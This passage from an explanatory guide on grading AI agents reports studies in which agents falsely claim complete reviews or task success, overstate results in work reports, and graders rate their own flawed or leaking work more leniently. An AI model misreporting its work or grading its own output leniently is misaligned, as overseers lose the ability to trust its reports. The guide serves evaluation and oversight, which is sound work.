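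More capable models weren't consistently more honest about gaps in their reviews. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 74%. Grok-4.6 did so in 10%, but in another 66% it didn't mention the gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. The percentages are specific to demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims.

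In one experiment from the same study, the choice of denominator reverses the conclusion. Six of the models did the jobs again, either alone or with instructions to delegate parts of the work to other agents. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that hid or denied the gap rose from 81% to 94%, but such reviews fell from 46% to about 31% of all 600 runs. A user would receive fewer misleading reports with delegation, even though the agents were less likely to admit a gap when there was one.

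In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled real conversations between software developers and coding agents, instead of using set tasks, and compared 435 agent reports with the logs of the work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported.

The 37% is the share of all reports that contained a false claim, even about a detail, whether or not the task succeeded. In one conversation, an agent created four to-do items as asked but reported the wrong total. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 37% of claimed successes were failures. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Such overstatements would inflate a success rate, but claims that users noticed and challenged may not be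 typical.

One of those conversations concerned a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request still had conflicts. Almost everything in the log looked like success, and a grader would have had to compare the push destination with the request to notice the error.

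Yang and colleagues also gave a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, the full log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in each report. It found 60% of those that the human annotators had marked. With a more detailed procedure based on the common types of false claim, it found 87%, and the annotators had also marked 91% of the claims it flagged. Many verification prompts resemble the simple question, with which a strong model missed 40% of the false claims despite having the full log.

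### Robot tasks and the newest models

Some of the most recent results come from robot tasks, where agents judge success largely from camera images. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write code to control a robot and state at the end whether they had succeeded. It published enough counts to work out all three shares for an agent using OpenAI's Astra and two using Anthropic's Opus, with 75 attempts each:

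| | Astra | Opus, reference set-up | Opus in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| False claims of success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Share of failed attempts | 15% | 34% | 27% |
| Share of success claims | 5% | 27% | 27% |
| Share of all attempts | 4% | 17% | 15% |

Astra's claims were fairly reliable here, though three false claims are too few to give a precise rate. The Opus figures look better than they should because many failed attempts ended without any claim. Among failed attempts where the agent made a claim, each Opus set-up claimed success in 48%, and Astra did so in 18%.

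The figures are much higher in *RUIBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, where 82% of failed attempts by Claude Code and 71% of those by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ended with a claim of completion. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap doesn't show which agent is more honest. The lower rates in *CodeActionBench* may be partly due to its instructions, which treat failure as a normal way to finish and provide a field for reporting it.

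Agents can also fail to recognise success. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 simulated household tasks in which the agent saw only camera images and had to report the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro made false reports in 25% of all attempts and GPT-5.4 in 54%, including wrong answers about whether something was switched on or open. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, reached the goal in 399 attempts, but in 201 of those it carried on until it ran out of steps and never reported success, so a success rate based on its reports would have missed half of its successes.

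In *RUIBench*, the agents often had enough evidence to tell that they had failed. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. An agent can carry out every movement correctly and still leave the object in the wrong place. Telling the agents which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim only from 88% to 81%.

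## Writing the success criterion and choosing what the grader sees

The refund grader has to judge whether the agent resolved the customer's request, and two careful people could read the same conversation and disagree. If the agent refunded $42 of a $60 order and the customer seemed content, one reader might pass the run and the other fail it. If the order was too old for a refund, the right result may be a polite refusal, and the grader's prompt has no rule for grading one.

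Anthropic suggests checking whether two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict using the criterion as worded. It also advises teams to include everything the grader checks in the agent's instructions. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an agent could fail because the tests looked for its script at a file path the task never mentioned.

### Five conditions for a refund

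The refund question can be split into five conditions, each with a yes-or-no answer. A run succeeds only if all five hold.

| Condition | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent acted on the order the customer meant | Model |
| 2. The decision to refund or refuse follows the shop's policy | Code for time and price limits, a model for the rest |
| 3. The amount is what the shop owed (zero for a refusal) | Code |
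| 4. The payment system shows exactly one completed refund of that amount (none for a refusal) | Code |
| 5. What the agent told the customer about the refund matches the payment record | Model |

The second condition lets a correct refusal count as a success. The fourth requires exactly one refund because an agent that retries after a slow reply could issue two.

People can write conditions like these consistently. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 220 tasks on real websites and lists what an agent had to verify in each. Every item had to be observable on the website, necessary to justify an answer, and independent of any particular answer or route. Two people separately wrote lists for 50 of the tasks, and a third judged that the lists matched on 48. By the same rules, "the agent apologised" is a poor condition for a refund because an apology isn't necessary.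 "The agent looked up the order before reading the policy" is also poor because it prescribes a route.

Conditions should also describe what happened rather than how well the work was going. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, had models read the full records of agents using desktop software and compared their labels with human ones. The best grader was nearly as accurate as humans at recognising when an agent had completed a step towards its goal (94 against 98 for humans on a 100-point accuracy measure). It did much worse at judging whether an agent was making progress (75 against 94) or whether a step was possible (62 against 92). A condition such as "Did the agent do everything it could?" requires both of the judgements on which the grader did worst.

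The model's part of the refund check could then read:

> Below are a conversation between a customer and our service agent, our refund policy, and the payment record. Answer each question with yes, no or cannot tell, and quote the line you relied on.
>
> 1. Did the agent act on the order the customer meant?
> 2. Does the policy support the agent's decision to refund or refuse?
> 3. Does everything the agent said about the refund match the payment record?

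A "cannot tell" option lets the grader avoid guessing when evidence is missing. Runs graded "cannot tell" should go to a person, because counting them as passes would credit the agent with successes that the evidence doesn't show.

### What to leave to code

Code should check whatever the shop's systems record in a fixed form, such as an order number, an amount or a payment status, because the agent's confident closing message can't influence the check. A model is needed where the answer depends on what someone meant, for example when a customer writes "the blue one, not the one from last week".

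The code has to test the right fact, though. One of Anthropic's example refund checks requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. An agent that refunded $90 on a $42 order would satisfy all three requirements. The example checks the refund's status separately because the list of tool calls shows only that the agent tried to issue a refund.

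Suppose the people who labelled the 200 refund runs also noted why each of the 27 false passes had failed:

| Reason | False passes |
|---|---|
| The payment never went through | 11 |
| The policy didn't allow the refund | 7 |
| The amount was wrong | 6 |
| The agent gave the customer a wrong date | 3 |

Code that checked conditions 3 and 4 would catch 17 of the 27 false passes. The combined check would then reject 50 of the 60 failed runs instead of 33, raising specificity from 55% to 83% without changing the model. This breakdown is invented, but a team can get a real one by reading its own false passes. The team would also have to measure the new check's error rates.

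### When graders agree with people on the wrong question

None of the five conditions covers customer satisfaction. Satisfaction is easy for people to rate, so a team might use it to validate a grader. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested whether this works, using airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, which determines success mostly with code.

Three people rated 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages and were asked to rate how the service felt, with the warning that "an agent can feel great yet not actually solve your problem". Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated the same conversations. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.83 for GPT-5.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The human raters' correlation with one another was also 0.85, so the models matched people about as well as people matched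 each other.

But satisfaction was almost unrelated to success. The agent failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations that people rated 5 or higher (57.5%), and in 57.3% of all 150. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no more informative. One of the 12 versions of the agent, which the researchers cut off after six steps, completed none of its tasks but received the second-highest average satisfaction.

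Forty conversations is a small number, and the 95% interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%, so a modest link between satisfaction and success is possible. The researchers had also deliberately crippled four of the 12 versions, all built on one model, so the failure rate isn't typical. They therefore ran two kinds of model grader on about 3,700 conversations by 25 more varied agents:

| Rater | Failure rate in approved conversations | Failure rate in all conversations | AUROC |
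|---|---|---|---|
| People rating satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Model rating satisfaction, messages only | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Model rating policy and task completion, with tool calls and the customer's goal | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The last grader halved the failure rate among approved conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to its access to evidence, but it was also asked a different question from the satisfaction grader, which may explain some or all of the improvement. It did less well when it graded conversations alongside the human raters, and 30 of the 63 it approved had failed.

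The grader's scores were more useful for comparing agents. They ranked the 25 agents in nearly the right order (rank correlation of 0.94 with true success). But among the 87 pairs of agents whose true success rates were less than 10 points apart, the grader scored the worse agent higher in 27. Teams often face such close comparisons when choosing between two versions of the same agent.

The human raters made no mistake in answering the question they were given. Their agreement with the models shows that the models can judge satisfaction, but doesn't show whether they can judge success. For the refund agent, the people who label the 200 runs need to see the payment record and judge the five conditions. If they only read the chats and decided whether each had gone well, a grader could agree with every label and still miss the customers who weren't paid.

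### What each kind of evidence reveals

Even a well-written condition is of little use if the grader can't see the relevant facts.

| Evidence | False passes it can prevent | False passes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | The agent admits failure or answers the wrong question | The agent makes a plausible false claim |
| Full record of steps | A tool returned an error, or the agent claims something it never looked up | A tool gave a false reply, or the agent left out a step that nobody noticed |
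| End state of the system | The refund is missing, duplicated or for the wrong amount | The agent misinformed the customer or broke a rule that the check doesn't cover |
| Reference answer | The result differs from a known correct one | The message matches the reference but the action failed |
| Tools for inspection | The problem is in a record that nobody put in the prompt | The grader looks in the wrong place or misreads what it finds |

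**Final message.** Nam and colleagues measured how much a grader can miss when it considers only whether the answer appears to complete the task. For each task they recorded three values, each 0 or 1: whether the answer looked successful (s), whether the agent had seen the required evidence (e), and whether that evidence supported the answer's main claims (g). They then averaged them in three ways:

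- Task success rate = average of s
- Evidence success rate = average of s × e
- Grounded success rate = average of s × e × g

An agent built on Gemini had a task success rate of 83.2% but a grounded success rate of 48.6%. In 12.7% of tasks, its answer looked successful although it had never seen the required evidence. In another 21.8%, it had seen the evidence but made claims that went beyond it.

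In one example, a user wanted information about burnout from the health website WebMD. The agent reached a search page with results such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", then replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, although that statement appeared nowhere on the screen.

The 35-point gap measures how often a reader of the final answer would credit the agent with checking something it hadn't properly checked. It isn't an error rate, because an unsupported answer can still be true. Proper checking matters most for facts that change, such as prices and refund dates, because a model can't get their current values from training.

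A full record of the agent's steps would reveal a failed payment call even if the agent's message was cheerful. It wouldn't expose the forged replies that Yin and colleagues planted in their online shop, because those looked like ordinary confirmations. Omissions are also hard to spot. In one retail conversation from *GAUGE*, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to the same purple shirt. The agent made 12 of the 13 correct tool calls, missed one order and said all the changes were complete. The grader with access to the tool calls gave the run 7 out of 7.

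Long records need preparation before grading. Nam and colleagues had a model first extract the relevant evidence from the screenshots as text, then grade the run from that text. Its verdicts agreed with human ones in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% when it worked from the screenshots. But extraction can lose evidence. In one case a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted text left out the visual details, so the grader couldn't confirm the claim.

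**End state.** For agents that change records over many turns, Anthropic found it more useful to check the final state than to judge each turn, because an agent can reach the right result by an unexpected route. Long tasks can also be checked at several points for the changes that should have happened by then. For refunds, the final state is the only evidence in the table that directly shows whether the payment went through, apart from tools that let the grader look it up.

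A check of the end state covers only what its author thought to include. If it tests only for a completed refund, it will pass a refund that the policy forbade. It will also pass an agent that promised the money by Friday when the bank needs ten days. Wang and colleagues point out that an end-state check gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails at the ninth. That doesn't distort the success rate, but it makes failures harder to diagnose.

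For a refund task, a reference end state with the correct order and amount is much more useful to the grader than a reference reply. A reply such as "Your $42 refund is on its way" would match the agent's message even if the payment had failed. Anthropic recommends preparing a known working solution for every test task and running the graders on it, which shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct result.

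References can also cause the opposite error, where the grader fails a good result. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in tau2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Live requests usually come without a prepared answer, so references are mainly useful for test tasks.

### Graders that can inspect the system

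A grader with tools can look up evidence for itself. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared graders that could only read with graders that could also use tools, on 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. The tasks covered web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each agent's actions to rebuild the final state, so that the grader could open the files or query the database.

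They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of passes that are true successes) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best grader without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so tools brought two weaker models to about its level.

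F1 takes no account of correctly rejected failures, which makes it a poor guide for someone worried about false passes. If half of the runs succeed, a grader that passes everything has an F1 of 67. The error rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 show where the improvement came from:

| Task type | Failed runs passed, without → with tools | Successful runs rejected, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
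| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

On file tasks, tools made the grader much better at recognising successes but hardly any better at catching failures. Even with direct access to the database, it passed more than half of the failed database runs. In one group of web research tasks, its false passes rose from 21% to 36%. GPT-5 mini benefited more on spreadsheets, where the share of failed runs it passed fell from 37% to 9%.

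Most of the remaining errors came after the grader had found the evidence. On file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 misread tool results in about 56% of its errors, reasoned badly from correct evidence in another 37%, and failed to use the right tools in only about 7%.

In one of these cases, the agent's task was to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The agent moved only one file from each pair. The grader confirmed this for seven pairs and considered the stricter reading, under which both files should have moved, but passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible". A written condition, "no file with a duplicate remains in the original folder", would have made it clear that both files had to move.

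In another task, the agent was supposed to fix a bug but changed an unrelated line. The grader analysed that change and never examined the faulty line. A reference answer that named the bug would probably have helped. More access wouldn't have, because the grader had already read the whole file.

For the refund agent, having code fetch the payment record every time is safer than relying on the grader to look it up. The grader's tools are more useful for finding problems nobody listed in advance, such as a second refund under another order number. The grader should have read-only access so that it can't alter the records it is checking.

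### One call or several

The three questions left to the model could go into one prompt or three. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods of grading with a rubric (a written description of what earns each score):

- **Single rubric:** one call with the full rubric.
- **Item list:** a separate yes-or-no call for each item, with the results added up.
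- **Decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software searches for wording that reduces errors on synthetic examples.

The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from expert scores, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. The researchers used either the item list or decomposition on each set of tasks, but not both.

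| Method | School essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | Agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Item list | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere. The item list did help the three smaller models on the biology answers, which had up to 22 items each. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. All five models in the comparison are now old, and newer ones may handle long rubrics better.

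This seems to support Anthropic's preference for a single call when grading its research agent. Anthropic's prompt named five criteria, and RAND's biology rubric contained the experts' full list of required points, so both results support asking about all the criteria together. They don't justify going back to one vague question such as "Did the agent resolve the request?"

The two settings also differ. Anthropic graded free-form research reports and published no figures, while Dev and colleagues measured how far grades fell from experts' numerical scores. RAND's decomposed criteria came from a model, with weights tuned on 85 synthetic examples, so their poor results are weak evidence about conditions written by people who know the task. The DNA-ordering test is the closest to the refund agent, and in it the item list had more than twice the error of the single rubric. But it covered only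 six tasks, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

In both settings the grader produced an overall score, which works better for a research report with one weak source than for a refund that never arrived. Anthropic's advice also seems to have changed since then. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a blog post that appears to summarise Anthropic's 2026 guide, says the guide advises against using a single judge to decide everything, and adds that separate graders make failures easier to diagnose.

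When a run must meet every condition to pass, each added check is another chance to reject a good run. If a model wrongly answers "no" to 2% of the conditions that hold, and its errors are independent, five conditions give a sensitivity of 0.98⁵, or 90%. If code checks two of the five without error, sensitivity rises to 0.98³, or 94%.

For the refund agent, the team could reasonably start by checking the payment facts in code and putting the three remaining questions in one call, with a separate answer to each. If the people labelling the 200 runs record a verdict on every condition, the team can see which question the model gets wrong and try moving it into its own call.

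## Choosing which model grades, and in what context

The refund agent's grader could run on the same model as the agent, a different model, or several models. A grader that shares the agent's model may overrate the agent's work for three reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

| Cause | What happens | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | The work appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the model rates it more gently | A fresh context | More reasoning before the rating |
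| Self-preference | The model favours text like its own, wherever it appears | A model from another family | Hiding the author's name |
| Missing knowledge | The model can't see an error because it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it | A payment record, a reference answer or a better-informed grader | A fresh context with the same model and evidence |

Suppose the shop's 30-day refund limit runs from the order date, but the model reads the policy as counting from delivery. An agent built on that model will approve late refunds, and a grader built on it will pass them. Moving the grading to a new conversation won't change how the model reads the policy.

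### Grading in the agent's own conversation

Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias with patches for SWE-bench, an older set of programming problems than SWE-bench Pro. They kept problems that a weaker model had failed, had GPT-5 write a patch for each, and ran the project's tests to see which patches worked. GPT-5 then rated the correctness of its patches in three arrangements:

| Where the patch stood | AUROC |
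|---|---|
| Fresh context, as material from the user | 0.99 |
| The model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| The same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

The model rated a failing patch above a working one about 1 time in 100 when grading in a fresh context, but 11 times in 100 when grading in the same reply. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias mainly produces false passes.

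The other tests covered ten models, and every model showed the bias in at least some settings. In one setting, the patches contained security flaws requested in planted code comments, and models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was their own earlier turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

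Explicitly stating who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, the average rating changed by at most about half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, to another model or to nobody. The bias appeared when the work's position in the conversation implied who wrote it.

Tests on other models' work can miss the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patch appeared in Sonnet's own previous turn or in the same reply as the rating. A team that tested a next-turn grader on another model's runs would find nothing wrong, and might then choose too lenient a pass mark for its own agent. The refund team's 200 labelled runs therefore have to come from the refund agent, and the grader has to receive them in the same position as the other 1,000.

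A fresh context alone is no reason to expect an AUROC of 0.99. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also used a fresh context, and on harder problems they did little better than chance. Khullar and colleagues also used simple tasks, so we don't know how large the bias is after a long session with many tool calls.

Asking for the grade in the next turn costs less, because the provider can reuse its processing of the conversation so far. In a fresh context, the team pays for the model to read the transcript again, but this costs little for a short refund chat. The refund prompt already presents the conversation as material to review. If the team sends it in a new conversation, self-attribution bias can't explain the 27 false passes.

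### Why a high score for its own work proves little

According to Khullar and colleagues, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and they linked this ability to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues gave a simpler explanation the same year: models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, which includes their own.

A model that scores its own answers above a rival's may simply have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B both judged which of them had answered each question better. Qwen preferred its own answer 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. Three strong models from other developers, voting together, preferred Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself, even though a comparison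 with Llama's judgments alone would suggest favouritism.

Their DBG score (the difference between the possibly biased judge and the "gold" judgment of the three outside models) makes this a general measure:

DBG = share of comparisons the model awards to itself − share the gold judgment awards to it

A positive score indicates self-preference, and Qwen2.5-72B scores −2.2 points in this example. In a test of different sizes of Qwen2.5 against the same Llama model, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1 points and the 0.5-billion version scored 41.7.

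The gold judgment comes from a panel of models. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled comparisons, and its overall win rate differed from theirs by three points, so a DBG score of two points means little. Larger scores were partly due to style. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

### Three more ways to hold quality fixed

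Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated every answer on qualities such as completeness, and the nine models rated the answers too. A regression then split each model's rating into parts:

rating = grader's general leniency + b × human rating + s (if the answer is its own) + f (if a related model wrote it) + adjustment for the quality rated + error

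The bias is s, the bonus the grader gives its own answers after the regression accounts for human opinion and general leniency. Suppose b, the weight on the human rating, is 0.8 and s is 0.25. Ignoring the other terms, if people rated two answers 0.5, the grader would give 0.4 to the one by another author and 0.65 to its own.

The real bonuses were much smaller. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers by about 0.02, on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. A bonus of 0.02 would barely change a team's mean score, though it could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

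Yes-or-no conditions don't remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade answers against conditions that a program could verify, such as "no commas" or a unit test for a piece of code. They looked only at conditions that an answer had failed, and compared how often the grader passed them:

ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own output / false-pass rate on unrelated models' output

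A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the code tests, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.8) and GPT-5 (20). On the simpler instructions, it was clearly above 1 for only two.

GPT-5's ratio could be so high because a strong programmer makes only subtle mistakes, which any grader would miss. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how difficult all 12 graders had found it to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with data. GPT-5 was still the most accurate of the 12 graders on code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio of 20 compares errors that were rare overall.

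On a medical benchmark with no programmatic check, GPT-5 scored its own output about 4 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five other models did. This bias was larger when graders compared two answers directly, which is one reason to prefer pass-or-fail conditions. It was also slightly larger when graders judged one condition per call instead of all of them together, which slightly favors the single call suggested for the refund agent.

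*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different models grade the same answers. Eight current models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. For each answer, the study subtracts the rank its author gave it from the average rank the other seven models gave it.

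Every model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher and Qwen3.8-27B 0.32 places higher. In 200 simulated consultations the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Showing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so hiding the names does not prevent it.

The study also shows that a simple win rate can be very misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of pairings, but the outside graders usually ranked that answer first too, and the model's bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen3.5-122B preferred its own answer in just 30.2% of pairings, yet ranked it 0.73 places higher than the outside graders did.

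A success rate depends on absolute scores, so a grader that ranks its own answers too high doesn't necessarily inflate it. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, probably because it scores strictly in general. If Terra graded its own work against a fixed pass mark, the success rate could be too low.

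### Errors the grader can't see

The medical result could also arise without the model favoring its own style. A model with false information about a drug's safety will include the error in its answer, then grade that answer as correct and mark down other models' correct answers. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so nobody can yet say how often this happened.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this problem in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and applied it to four earlier studies. They measured how likely a grader was to vote for its own answer on questions where that answer was worse than a competitor's. They then replaced the grader's answer with another model's, also worse than the competitor's, and measured again. If the grader votes for both equally often, it is failing to tell which answer is better rather than favouring itself.

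Only 51% of the earlier results, each for one model on one dataset, stayed statistically significant after this comparison. On average, the grader's difficulty with hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method had measured. The figures for Qwen2.5 on one set of general requests show how the correction works:

| Grader | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for other models' worse answers |
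|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model, the one with a DBG score of 41.7, voted for its own worse answers about half the time. It did the same for other models' worse answers, so its votes were effectively random. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favoured their own work. Chen and colleagues had concluded that larger models are less biased, but the corrected figures suggest the opposite.

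The remaining bias is concentrated in certain models and tasks. It was significant in all six tests on translation and truthfulness, and for seven of 11 graders on a general-knowledge exam, where Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. On mathematics, it remained for only two of 11. On the news summaries from the 2024 self-recognition study, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries about 20 points less often than for other models' worse ones.

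These models are old, and some of the tests are small. The 20-point bias that remained for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is based on 20 questions. But the correction doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers chose the replacement answers, since the results were similar, though less precise, when they used only answers with the same mistake as the grader's. Given this and the code results for newer models, self-preference is a real bias in some strong models but a poor default explanation for false passes. Kaddour and colleagues' test with swapped patches also supports this conclusion.

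A grader that lacks the knowledge to judge an output needs better evidence, such as the worked solution that helped GPT-4 grade mathematics answers or the payment record for the refund agent.

### Using another model family

To avoid self-preference, a team should choose a grader from a different company than the one that made the agent's model. In *Play Favorites*, the GPT and Claude models favoured other models in their own families as well as themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for image captions. All 12 models tested favoured their own captions, even after the scores were adjusted for grader strictness and caption quality, and within some families the models favoured each other.

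A different brand doesn't guarantee a different model, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice exam. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

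Switching families can also lose more accuracy than it gains. On the code tests used by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 had the strongest self-preference but was correct in 97% of its verdicts overall, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemma 3 27B. A team whose agent runs on GPT-5 could reasonably switch to Claude, but Gemma's extra errors would probably outweigh any gain in impartiality.

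The refund team can choose a grader by running each candidate on the 200 labelled runs and comparing sensitivity and specificity. If the difference is small, such as one grader rejecting 33 of the 60 failed runs and another rejecting 36, it could easily be luck, and it makes sense to choose the grader from a different model family than the agent.

### Why a panel adds less than it seems

A panel of graders from several companies solves the problem only if the graders' mistakes are unrelated. Otherwise, they may all miss the same failure. In the exam data collected by Kim and colleagues, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

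Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. Adding more similar graders could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

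The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a team needs labelled data to identify the best member. Keeping just one model from each family didn't help, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

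The same φ shows what a second grader might do for the refund agent. Suppose it has the same 95% sensitivity and 55% specificity as the current grader, and a run counts as a success only if both pass it:

| | One grader | Two, unrelated errors | Two, φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed (of 60) | 27 | 12 | 18 |
| Successful runs passed (of 140) | 133 | 126 | 129 |

The second grader still removes nine false passes, but it also rejects four successes. A majority vote would help much less, because each grader passes 45% of failed runs, which is close to half. Even nine graders with independent errors would pass 38% of failed runs by majority vote.

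The real gain could be smaller than in the table, because φ is probably far higher for some failures than for others. If a payment fails and the chat contains no sign of it, every grader that reads only the chat will tend to pass the run. Combining a model with a check of the payment system is better than combining two models, because the model and the system check fail in different ways.

Graders with a different internal design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary graders with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, three ordinary graders repeated its mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated the mistakes.

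Some of those shared mistakes may come from noisy human labels or from rating conventions missing from the graders' instructions, either of which could make the graders agree with each other more than with people. The ordinary graders cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models, so a team can save money by sending only the doubtful cases to the ordinary graders. But this arrangement beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the thresholds chosen in hindsight.

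Panels reduce favouritism because the other members can outvote a model that favours its own output. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models lowered self-preference without eliminating it. Disagreement within a panel also helps identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. Kohli's nine graders were right on 91% of the items on which they were unanimous and on 63% of the rest. The refund team could therefore send split verdicts to a person, as long as it remembers that unanimous verdicts can also be wrong.

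### A separate, sceptical evaluator

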